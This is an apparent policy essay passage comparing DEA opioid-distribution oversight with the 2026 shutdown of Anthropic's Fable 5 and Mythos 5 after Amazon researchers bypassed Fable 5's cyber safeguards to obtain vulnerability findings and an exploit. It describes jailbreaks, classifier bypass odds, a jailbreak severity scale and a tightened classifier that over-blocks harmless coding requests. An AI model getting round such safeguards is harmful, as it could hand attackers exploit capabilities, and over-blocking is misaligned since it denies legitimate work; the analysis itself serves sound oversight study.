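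The distributors argued that they did not create the demand and only filled orders from licensed pharmacies for prescriptions by licensed doctors. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), the subcommittee's chairman replied that they also had a duty to know their customers. His reply is convincing for Kermit, where the volume alone showed there was a problem. The distributors' defence is stronger for ordinary pharmacies, because a distributor cannot examine patients or second-guess every prescription.

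### Late data and lost reports

The main account of the DEA's performance is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Some companies sent their shipment data monthly and others quarterly, and the agency often waited for a full year's figures before analysing them. An official explained that problems emerging in 2018 would not show up until 2019. The shipment database also left out some opioids, including tramadol, which Florida medical examiners had detected in hundreds of people who died of overdoses.

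The DEA blamed technical limits, such as errors in the companies' submissions that staff had to correct by hand. But in November 2005 its officials were already using October's shipment reports to question McKesson about six internet pharmacies, so the agency could act on fresh data when it chose to. It usually looked up the data only after a tip or an undercover operation had identified a target. Robert Patterson, then the DEA's acting head, agreed at a House committee hearing that the raw figures would have revealed the shipments to Kermit.

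Suspicious-order reports fared worse. The DEA created a database for them in 2008, but the inspector general found that it held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Those eight had broken the rules before and had agreed to report to headquarters. The others sent their reports to local offices, as the regulations required, and the staff there could not find them. One manager called the database a "joke", and local offices had no access to it until 2017.

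The Drug Enforcement Administration had few investigators for diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use. In 2006 it had two in all of West Virginia, and by 2017 it had 511 nationwide, or one for every 3,300 registrants. Headquarters judged local offices on whether they completed a yearly schedule of inspections, which left little time for new leads. One office ran a campaign outside its schedule that persuaded 134 pharmacies to give up their registrations, but the office's manager felt her superiors would have preferred the scheduled inspections.

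Meanwhile, the DEA allowed more opioids onto the market. It sets a yearly limit on national production, and raised the limit for oxycodone from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013. It made no large cut until 2017. Quartz's *DEA oversight of pharmacies failed as US opioid crisis worsened* reports that opioid makers have defended themselves by saying they followed the agency's quotas and rules.

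### Why suspensions fell

The inspector general counted both kinds of order for each fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspensions | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

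The agency said the peak was unusual because in 2011 and 2012 it had closed many of Florida's "pill mills", clinics and pharmacies that sold opioids to almost anyone who paid. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspensions in fiscal 2010 to 2012, but only one of the 43 in the next five years. This explains some of the decline, but suspensions in the rest of the country also fell by two-thirds, from about 26 a year to about 8.

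The DEA's lawyers had become more cautious. In February 2012 a federal judge temporarily blocked the DEA's suspension of a Cardinal warehouse in Florida because the agency had not shown how the warehouse posed an imminent threat. The judge let the suspension go ahead later that month, after seeing evidence the DEA had left out, but criticized the agency's preparation in several cases. The DEA's lawyers then began asking for more proof, often including a medical expert's opinion. Patterson accepted that finding an expert and getting an opinion could take weeks, and that the delay made it harder to persuade a court that the danger was imminent.

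Patterson called relations between the lawyers and the investigators "toxic", and some investigators stopped submitting cases. Prosecutors also asked the DEA to wait while they gathered evidence for criminal trials. Sav-Rite No. 1 kept its registration for more than two years after a 2009 raid closed its owner's other pharmacy, and it received between one and two million more doses in that time.

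John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative judge, described enforcement in 2014 as "stunningly low for a national program". Orders to show cause rose after that year, but the rise is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks, because 64% of the agency's cases in fiscal 2015 followed a state's decision to withdraw someone's licence, which made them easy to win.

Industry influence is another possible cause. The Washington Post reported in 2016 that drug companies had hired dozens of DEA officials. But the House committee read the agency's emails and attributed the delays to cautious, perhaps overly cautious, lawyering rather than improper influence. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this does not prove capture, though the effect on the public was much the same as if the agency had been captured.

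### The 2016 Act

The law did not define "imminent danger" until April 2016, when President Obama signed the *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016*. The Act required the DEA to show a "substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse. In ordinary cases, it also let companies propose a plan to correct their faults before they lost their registration.

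The distributors' trade association had pushed for the law for several years, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Prescription-drug abuse legislation signed into law* (2016). Joseph Rannazzisi, who ran the DEA's diversion office until 2015, opposed it and told congressional staff in 2014 that it would protect criminals. In a 2017 law review article, Mulrooney and a co-author argued that the new test made it nearly impossible to suspend a distributor. A pharmacy dispenses a distributor's pills, usually on a doctor's prescription, before anyone takes them, so it is hard to show that the warehouse itself poses an immediate threat.

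The agency's official position was milder. Neil Doherty, a senior official, told Congress that the DEA had helped negotiate the bill's final wording and had not recommended a veto. Both chambers passed the bill by unanimous consent, and it became controversial only after the Post and the television programme *60 Minutes* investigated it in October 2017.

Supporters said that companies needed to know what could lead the DEA to close them, and that patients suffer when a warehouse suddenly stops shipping. The concern for patients is serious, because a large distribution centre supplies many pharmacies that have done nothing wrong. The argument about clarity is weaker, because the definition of imminent danger covered when the DEA could close a company, but not when an order was suspicious. Claims Journal's *Oklahoma Reaches $250M Opioid Settlement with Drug Distributors* (2022) reports that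 AmerisourceBergen later complained of walking a "legal and ethical tightrope" without clear guidance on which orders to refuse.

Suspensions fell from 59 to 5 before the Act passed, so the Act did not cause that fall. They rose to 20 in fiscal 2018, when the new test was in force. Courts have upheld some suspensions since then. In *Gulf Med Pharmacy, Inc. v. Dhillon*, for example, a pharmacy asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to lift a suspension in 2020 and lost.

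These figures are weak evidence for or against Mulrooney's objection, however. Even at the peak, in fiscal 2011 and 2012, all but four suspensions were of pharmacies or practitioners such as doctors, so the Act could have made distributors almost immune without changing the totals much. In February 2018 the Justice Department asked Congress to replace "substantial likelihood" with "probable cause", a test the courts already knew well. But the 2016 wording was still in force when the West Virginia court described it in October 2019.

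### A central database and a clearinghouse

Congress dealt with the lost reports in October 2018 through the SUPPORT Act, a broad opioid law. Companies must now send suspicious-order reports to DEA headquarters as well as to the local office. The law gave the agency a year to build a central database, and the DEA opened an online reporting system in October 2019. The DEA must also tell distributors, at least every quarter, how many companies supply a given pharmacy and how many opioids it receives in total, so a pharmacy can no longer easily hide its purchases by splitting them among distributors.

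The agency had already improved its use of shipment data. Between January 2016 and June 2018 it identified 160 distributors that had shipped potentially excessive amounts of opioids and 7,680 pharmacies that had bought them, or about 15 pharmacies for each of its investigators. With better detection, the delay now came in deciding which cases to pursue. In its response to the inspector general, the DEA pointed to more than $194 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2017, more than in the previous seven years combined, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019).

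The states went further by suing the companies. In 2022 the three large distributors settled with 46 states and many local governments for up to $21 billion over 18 years. McKesson's share is $7.9 billion, hundreds of times what it paid in 2008, according to FreightWaves' *Drug distributors propose wide-ranging opioid settlement*. According to the Texas Attorney General, the settlement also created an independent monitor and a clearinghouse that is meant to combine the distributors' sales data and flag suspicious orders. Distributors can then compare a pharmacy's orders from all three companies without relying on the DEA.

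The clearinghouse has taken time to set up. The National Opioid Settlement (2022) invited bids to build it in May 2022, starting with sales data and adding pharmacies' dispensing records where possible. In an undated account of its monitoring programme, McKesson still described the clearinghouse as a future project. So there is not yet good public evidence of how many bad orders it stops.

Distributors must also, for ten years, use data to set thresholds for pharmacy orders, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The New York Times reported in 2023 that pharmacies were hitting these limits and turning away patients with valid prescriptions, including for drugs that are not opioids. Distributors that had shipped far too much now had strong reasons to undersupply pharmacies. Nobody has published a count of patients who went without medicine that could be compared with the overdoses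 the limits prevented.

### Each waiting for the other

In the early 2000s the DEA relied on distributors to report suspicious orders, and its officials later said that many did not. Some distributors relied on the DEA to identify problem customers. The chairman of Miami-Luken, a regional distributor, testified that its former managers sent the agency their sales data and assumed it would warn them about any such customer. Cardinal told a court in 2012 that it had asked the DEA to name customers who were diverting drugs and had promised to stop supplying them, but the agency refused.

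The DEA had a reason to refuse, because a pharmacy on such a list could lose its suppliers without any chance to answer the accusation. But if the agency would not name suspect pharmacies, it needed to bring cases against them itself, and often it did not. Over two months in 2008, H.D. Smith reported 67 orders from Tug Valley Pharmacy in Williamson and warned the DEA that two doctors had written about 87% of the pharmacy's hydrocodone prescriptions. Both doctors eventually lost or gave up their registrations, but the House committee found no order of either kind against the pharmacy. In 2015 the DEA cited sales to Tug Valley in a case against Miami-Luken.

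Distributors could also take the DEA's silence as approval. AmerisourceBergen told the committee that pharmacies kept their DEA registrations after the company reported them. Another distributor could see the registration and assume the pharmacy was safe to supply, and the DEA could assume from the continuing shipments that a distributor had checked.

A second overseer helps only if each one works as if it were alone. Suppose that a company and an agency each miss 20% of dangerous customers, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both then miss only

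0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If each relaxes because it expects the other to catch what it misses, and each now misses half, they jointly miss

0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

That is worse than one careful overseer working alone. The result would be worse still if the same customers deceived both.

AI developers and agencies could fall into the same pattern. A developer might treat a government test as proof that a model is safe to release, while the agency assumes that the developer will catch whatever the test missed. A developer that reports a dangerous user might consider the matter closed when no one at the agency has read the report. To prevent this, the agency could acknowledge each report within a fixed time and say whether it is taking over the case, without revealing what it knows about the user. Until the agency takes over, the developer would remain responsible for deciding whether to cut off the user's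 access.

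## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after American and British government testers had tried to defeat its safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny the model to foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The testing had not settled who would decide how to respond if someone found a weakness after release.

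The order also covered Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber work. A user who got past the classifiers might have the abilities of Mythos 5 without any vetting.

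### From release to return

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the release. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

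| Date (New York time) | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has switched off both models for all users |
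| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Accounts differ on the government's contact with Anthropic on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. But a person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*).

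According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Cai and Haslett describe three calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and failed to persuade anyone. Both sides agree that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after receiving a legal order.

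Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. The government's testers were the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading models for the Commerce Department. Both told Anthropic that its first changes were not good enough, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Heads of several agencies approved the later changes one by one.

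Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5. In a letter dated 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic offer it to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Why the order was about foreigners

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it must stop a particular export until it has a licence. The department does not have to publish the letter or wait for public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's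 export-control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a power to impose interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain it.

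No American law lets an agency recall an AI model because its safeguards are weak. The government could use export law instead, but only by treating the flaw as something foreign spies could use. Export law also applies inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. As written, the order would have barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using Fable 5 while leaving it available to an American criminal.

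The order shut the models down for everyone only because Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality. When Amodei called Lutnick to say the models would have to go offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, the US official told Axios. A company that already checked passports could have obeyed the same letter while leaving millions of Americans able to exploit the flaw.

Lawyers also doubt that using a model counts as receiving an export. The export rules restrict the "release" of technology, but a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules on deemed exports exempt even compiled code, from which a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source. Mayer Brown adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software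 was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to change this.

The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model from its answers, as Chinese companies have tried to do with Claude. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible and the facts "murky". On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

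As an emergency power, the letter was faster than anything the FDA has for most medicines, but it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. Bloomberg obtained a copy and also found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, what would get the order lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A limit of ten business days, like the one on the SEC's trading suspensions, would have ended the order at almost the same time as it actually ended. But customers would have known the date in advance, and Commerce would have needed better grounds to keep the order in place past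 the limit.

### How serious was the flaw?

The government's public case consists mainly of statements by officials. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Kessler told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. None of these officials described what the tests had found.

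According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. All eight models tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic's account is the only source for these comparisons.

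Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as ordinary defensive work and calls the order misguided. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* says nearly 80 security experts asked the government to lift the controls. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, so the other signatories were probably judging what AI models can do in general.

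Anthropic and officials disagree largely because Anthropic measured what the researchers obtained, while officials worried about what the next person might obtain the same way. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because even completely breaking its safeguards would not give anyone Mythos's abilities.

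Anthropic answered that its classifiers have a "safety margin". They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless material. It said the Amazon bypass fell within this margin and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour.

But Anthropic's own documents show that skilled testers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites this from the model's published documentation and describes the severity of the Amazon bypass as unresolved. Anthropic may well be right that the Amazon results were harmless, and officials may also have been right to doubt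 the safeguards. The Amazon report could settle whether those results were harmless, but assessing the safeguards required further attempts to bypass them.

### A fast order and a slow repair

Neither Anthropic nor the government detected the weakness that led to the order. Officials took about a day to act on it, and Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. Ofcom, by comparison, had issued no provisional decision on X nine months after opening its investigation. The American order was quick partly because Lutnick did not have to publish reasons, consult other departments or hear Anthropic formally. The repair and the negotiations took another eighteen days.

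During that time Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Suppose exactly 99% of attempts fail and each attempt is independent. Someone who tried 100 times would then have a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones should attract the attention of Anthropic's monitoring. The company also says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker. Still, the figure describes one known technique and gives no measure of how Fable 5 would withstand a new one.

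The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. The water utility's engineer may now find that a request for help repairing a program is blocked. Fable 5 notifies the user of the block and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 found. If so, the new classifier mostly moves the same work to another model, and users have more harmless requests blocked for very little extra safety.

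Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment is hard to reconcile with the shutdown, because the government had found the old safeguards too weak to leave in place. It is also hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong by industry standards but not strong enough for a model like this. A short public summary of its tests would show whether that was the reason.

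### What Amazon and the White House stood to gain

Amazon had several interests in the matter. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of the company's computing power and sells access to its models, but also develops competing models. Fortune (2026) gives a generous reading of Amazon's conduct, that its researchers were genuinely alarmed, and a more cynical one.

More evidence supports the generous reading of Amazon's motives. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw before Jassy told the government, and Jassy said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all leading models. Those sources also say he raised the matter on a call about something else, while one of Cai and Haslett's sources says Amazon was answering a request for feedback. A spokesperson confirmed to the Miami Herald that the shutdown hurt Amazon's cloud business.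 Amazon also owns a large stake in Anthropic, which makes it less likely that it meant to damage the company.

Amazon's motive also matters less because the government could check the report. A tip from an interested party can be accurate, and regulators would learn very little if they listened only to people with nothing to gain. The danger is that they act before checking, and in this case officials had less than a day to check.

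The administration's conflict with Anthropic is more troubling. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. After the order, an administration official told Axios "they screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude at the company might settle the matter.

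Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. There is evidence of a separate security concern that began before Fable 5 existed. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organizations that would receive an earlier Mythos model, and it later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the release on 9 June.

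*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single source who said that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the bypass. The claim would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Officials would learn nothing new about Mythos 5 from a way past Fable 5's safeguards, since Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and relied on the vetting of its users. Officials worried about those users would have wanted to restrict both models, and would have let Mythos 5 return to approved American organizations first. Alternatively, the order may have covered both simply because they share one underlying model.

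Later in June OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic. Resentment could still have been one cause among several. Carpenter and Moss's standard for alleging capture requires a critic to show that officials moved policy away from the public interest and meant to do so, and bad relations are far from enough to show that. Anthropic also had an interest in seeing the flaw as minor, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

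### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak was. After the order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic published an early version in July, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores each jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
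- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique. One that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, or that takes months of specialist work, scores zero.

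The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if no fix is possible soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then would have been serious because no other tool could, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

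On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0, since every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. An official who thought the bypass might lead to the full abilities of Mythos would score it much higher. The scale therefore narrows the June dispute to the capability gain, which testers can measure by giving the same tasks to other models, but it does not settle the dispute. It still matters who measures the gain, because Anthropic proposes to use the scale to guide its own responses, and if a developer underestimates the gain at the start, nobody has to raise the low score that results. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models.

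Another weakness of comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is that the baseline changes. Each powerful model that a company releases becomes part of what is "already available", so an identical jailbreak of the next model scores lower. Over a few years, several developers could make attackers much more dangerous without any single jailbreak rating above CJS-1. The scale is better suited to deciding whether to withdraw one model today than to judging whether the whole industry has gone too far.

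CNAS proposes a similar scale, with an added measure of whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long tasks the model carries out on its own. This distinction would have been useful for the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the hackers stood out for combining ordinary techniques into a nearly continuous attack.

### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It will assign staff to help the testers. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate, notify officials and share the new safeguards for testing. It also committed to setting aside computing power for joint research, staffing its jailbreak reporting channels around the clock and working towards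 a voluntary industry standard.

The commitments are not entirely voluntary. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep them, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. But they are loosely worded, because they set no deadline for "quickly" and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. It considered the Amazon bypass minor, so under these commitments it might not have told the government about it. Requiring Anthropic to report every jailbreak that an outside tester considers serious would close this gap, though some of the reports would not be worth reading.

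Early access would not have prevented the crisis, because the government already had it. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company gave notice of the release several times and that officials did not object. Anthropic says they explicitly approved it. Officials seem to have thought that approval depended on the safeguards working, while Anthropic had warned publicly that some jailbreaks were bound to occur. Agreeing before release on how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify a shutdown would have helped more than extra weeks of testing.

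### Mistake, precaution or lever

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order hardly improved safety. An attacker who wanted the results in Amazon's report could get them from a Chinese model that no American order can switch off. Defenders lost the best tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and a service for hundreds of millions of people stopped overnight. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. The writer objects especially because the White House had chosen a voluntary system of review ten days earlier. On this view, the order was a large wrongful restriction, and a private warning with a deadline of a few days would have been enough.

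The case for precaution is that officials could not know this on 12 June. They had a report from a credible company, a supporting opinion from the NSA and the word of a developer with a product to defend. Suppose that each day of shutdown does society 1 unit of harm, and that each day of leaving the model on does 50 units if the bypass unlocks Mythos's abilities. Switching the model off is then worthwhile if the chance of that is above 2%. With these invented numbers, even someone who thought Anthropic was probably right should have wanted a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real jailbreak, but he still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

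The same calculation makes a long pause harder to defend, since the chance should fall as testers try the bypass and find nothing worse. A few days without Fable 5 seems reasonable given what officials knew. Justifying eighteen days would take evidence that the danger was still substantial after the first week, and the government has not published any. The case for pausing Mythos 5 is much weaker unless officials had a specific reason to suspect one of its vetted users, because cutting them off mainly hurt defenders.

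Others may value the order because it gives the government leverage over developers. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to cooperate when the review was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". The FDA got Sarepta to stop shipping a gene therapy in much the same way, without issuing an order, because the company needed the agency's goodwill. CEPA, another Washington think tank, criticizes this use of coercive power but accepts that voluntary arrangements may need some behind them. After the order, Anthropic built the classifier, sent its engineers to Washington and put its promises in writing.

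But the government may have used this power on a company that was already willing to cooperate. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of leading models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic had also worked with government testers for nearly two years. The effect on less willing developers will depend on whether such an order would hold up in court, where the department would have to defend its claim that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

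The order could also discourage people from looking for flaws and reporting them. The government learned of this flaw only because Amazon did both. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", according to Herrera and Nolan. Researchers may keep quiet if they expect a report to shut down a product that customers and colleagues rely on, and developers may invite fewer outsiders to test their models.

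## Government review before release: American, British and European bodies

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves which outsiders could use a hazardous model before the public did. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages and shared it with selected partners.

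By 2026 the best-known schemes were for cyber defence. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, including Amazon and Microsoft, received its Mythos models early, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI's Daybreak was a similar group for its own cybersecurity model. Both were meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. The water utility would benefit only if it, or the maker of its control software, was chosen as a partner.

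The developers knew best what their models could do, but they also had customers to please. Early users often included major corporate customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what an excluded organization can do about its exclusion. The developers running Glasswing and Daybreak did not have to answer these questions, because the schemes were private.

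### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. A leaked draft had asked for access to new models 90 days before release, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks for up to 30 days and describes a review with four parts:

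- The director of the NSA uses classified tests to set a threshold of cyber capability. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building reaches the threshold.
- If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model.
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners.

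The order places the 30 days before the partners' preview, so the public may wait considerably longer. Some press accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that statement applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable 5 under export law ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, even if the restriction went against its spirit.

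The NSA does not publish its threshold, so developers cannot know it in advance the way traders know that a 7% fall will halt the stock market. This secrecy is defensible, because a published test would show hostile governments what the NSA looks for and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.

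The threshold also covers only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall below it. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI evaluates biological and chemical dangers under separate voluntary agreements. But the order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and requires them only to consult CAISI's parent department.

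The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. Developers may decline to take part, the review may be too short to find the risks, and it is unclear how agencies will pay for the work. Federal systems would also hold details of many companies' models together, which could attract attackers.

### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Accounts differ on who chose the first users. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, wrote that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean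 anything from sending the government a list to asking its permission.

On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI, which had waited twelve days, said that such a process should not become the long-term default. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, warned that restricting access to American models departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

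On 17 July CNBC, relying on two unnamed people, reported that officials were dictating which companies and other bodies could have early access to new models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, and Quartz (2026) added that the decisions would run through a new government programme called Gold Eagle, but both were repeating CNBC and do not independently confirm its story. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies eager to join the "trusted partner" programme but unsure how.

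The evidence that officials chose the users is firmer for Mythos 5, because the Commerce Secretary's June letter came with a list of approved organizations. But the letter relied on export controls that he soon withdrew, so it does not prove that officials chose the users of later models.

The White House denies that it approves releases. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That is accurate about the executive order, which gives officials no power to stop a release, but it poorly describes the release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI changed both the timing and the scope when the government asked. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight.

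### The unpublished framework

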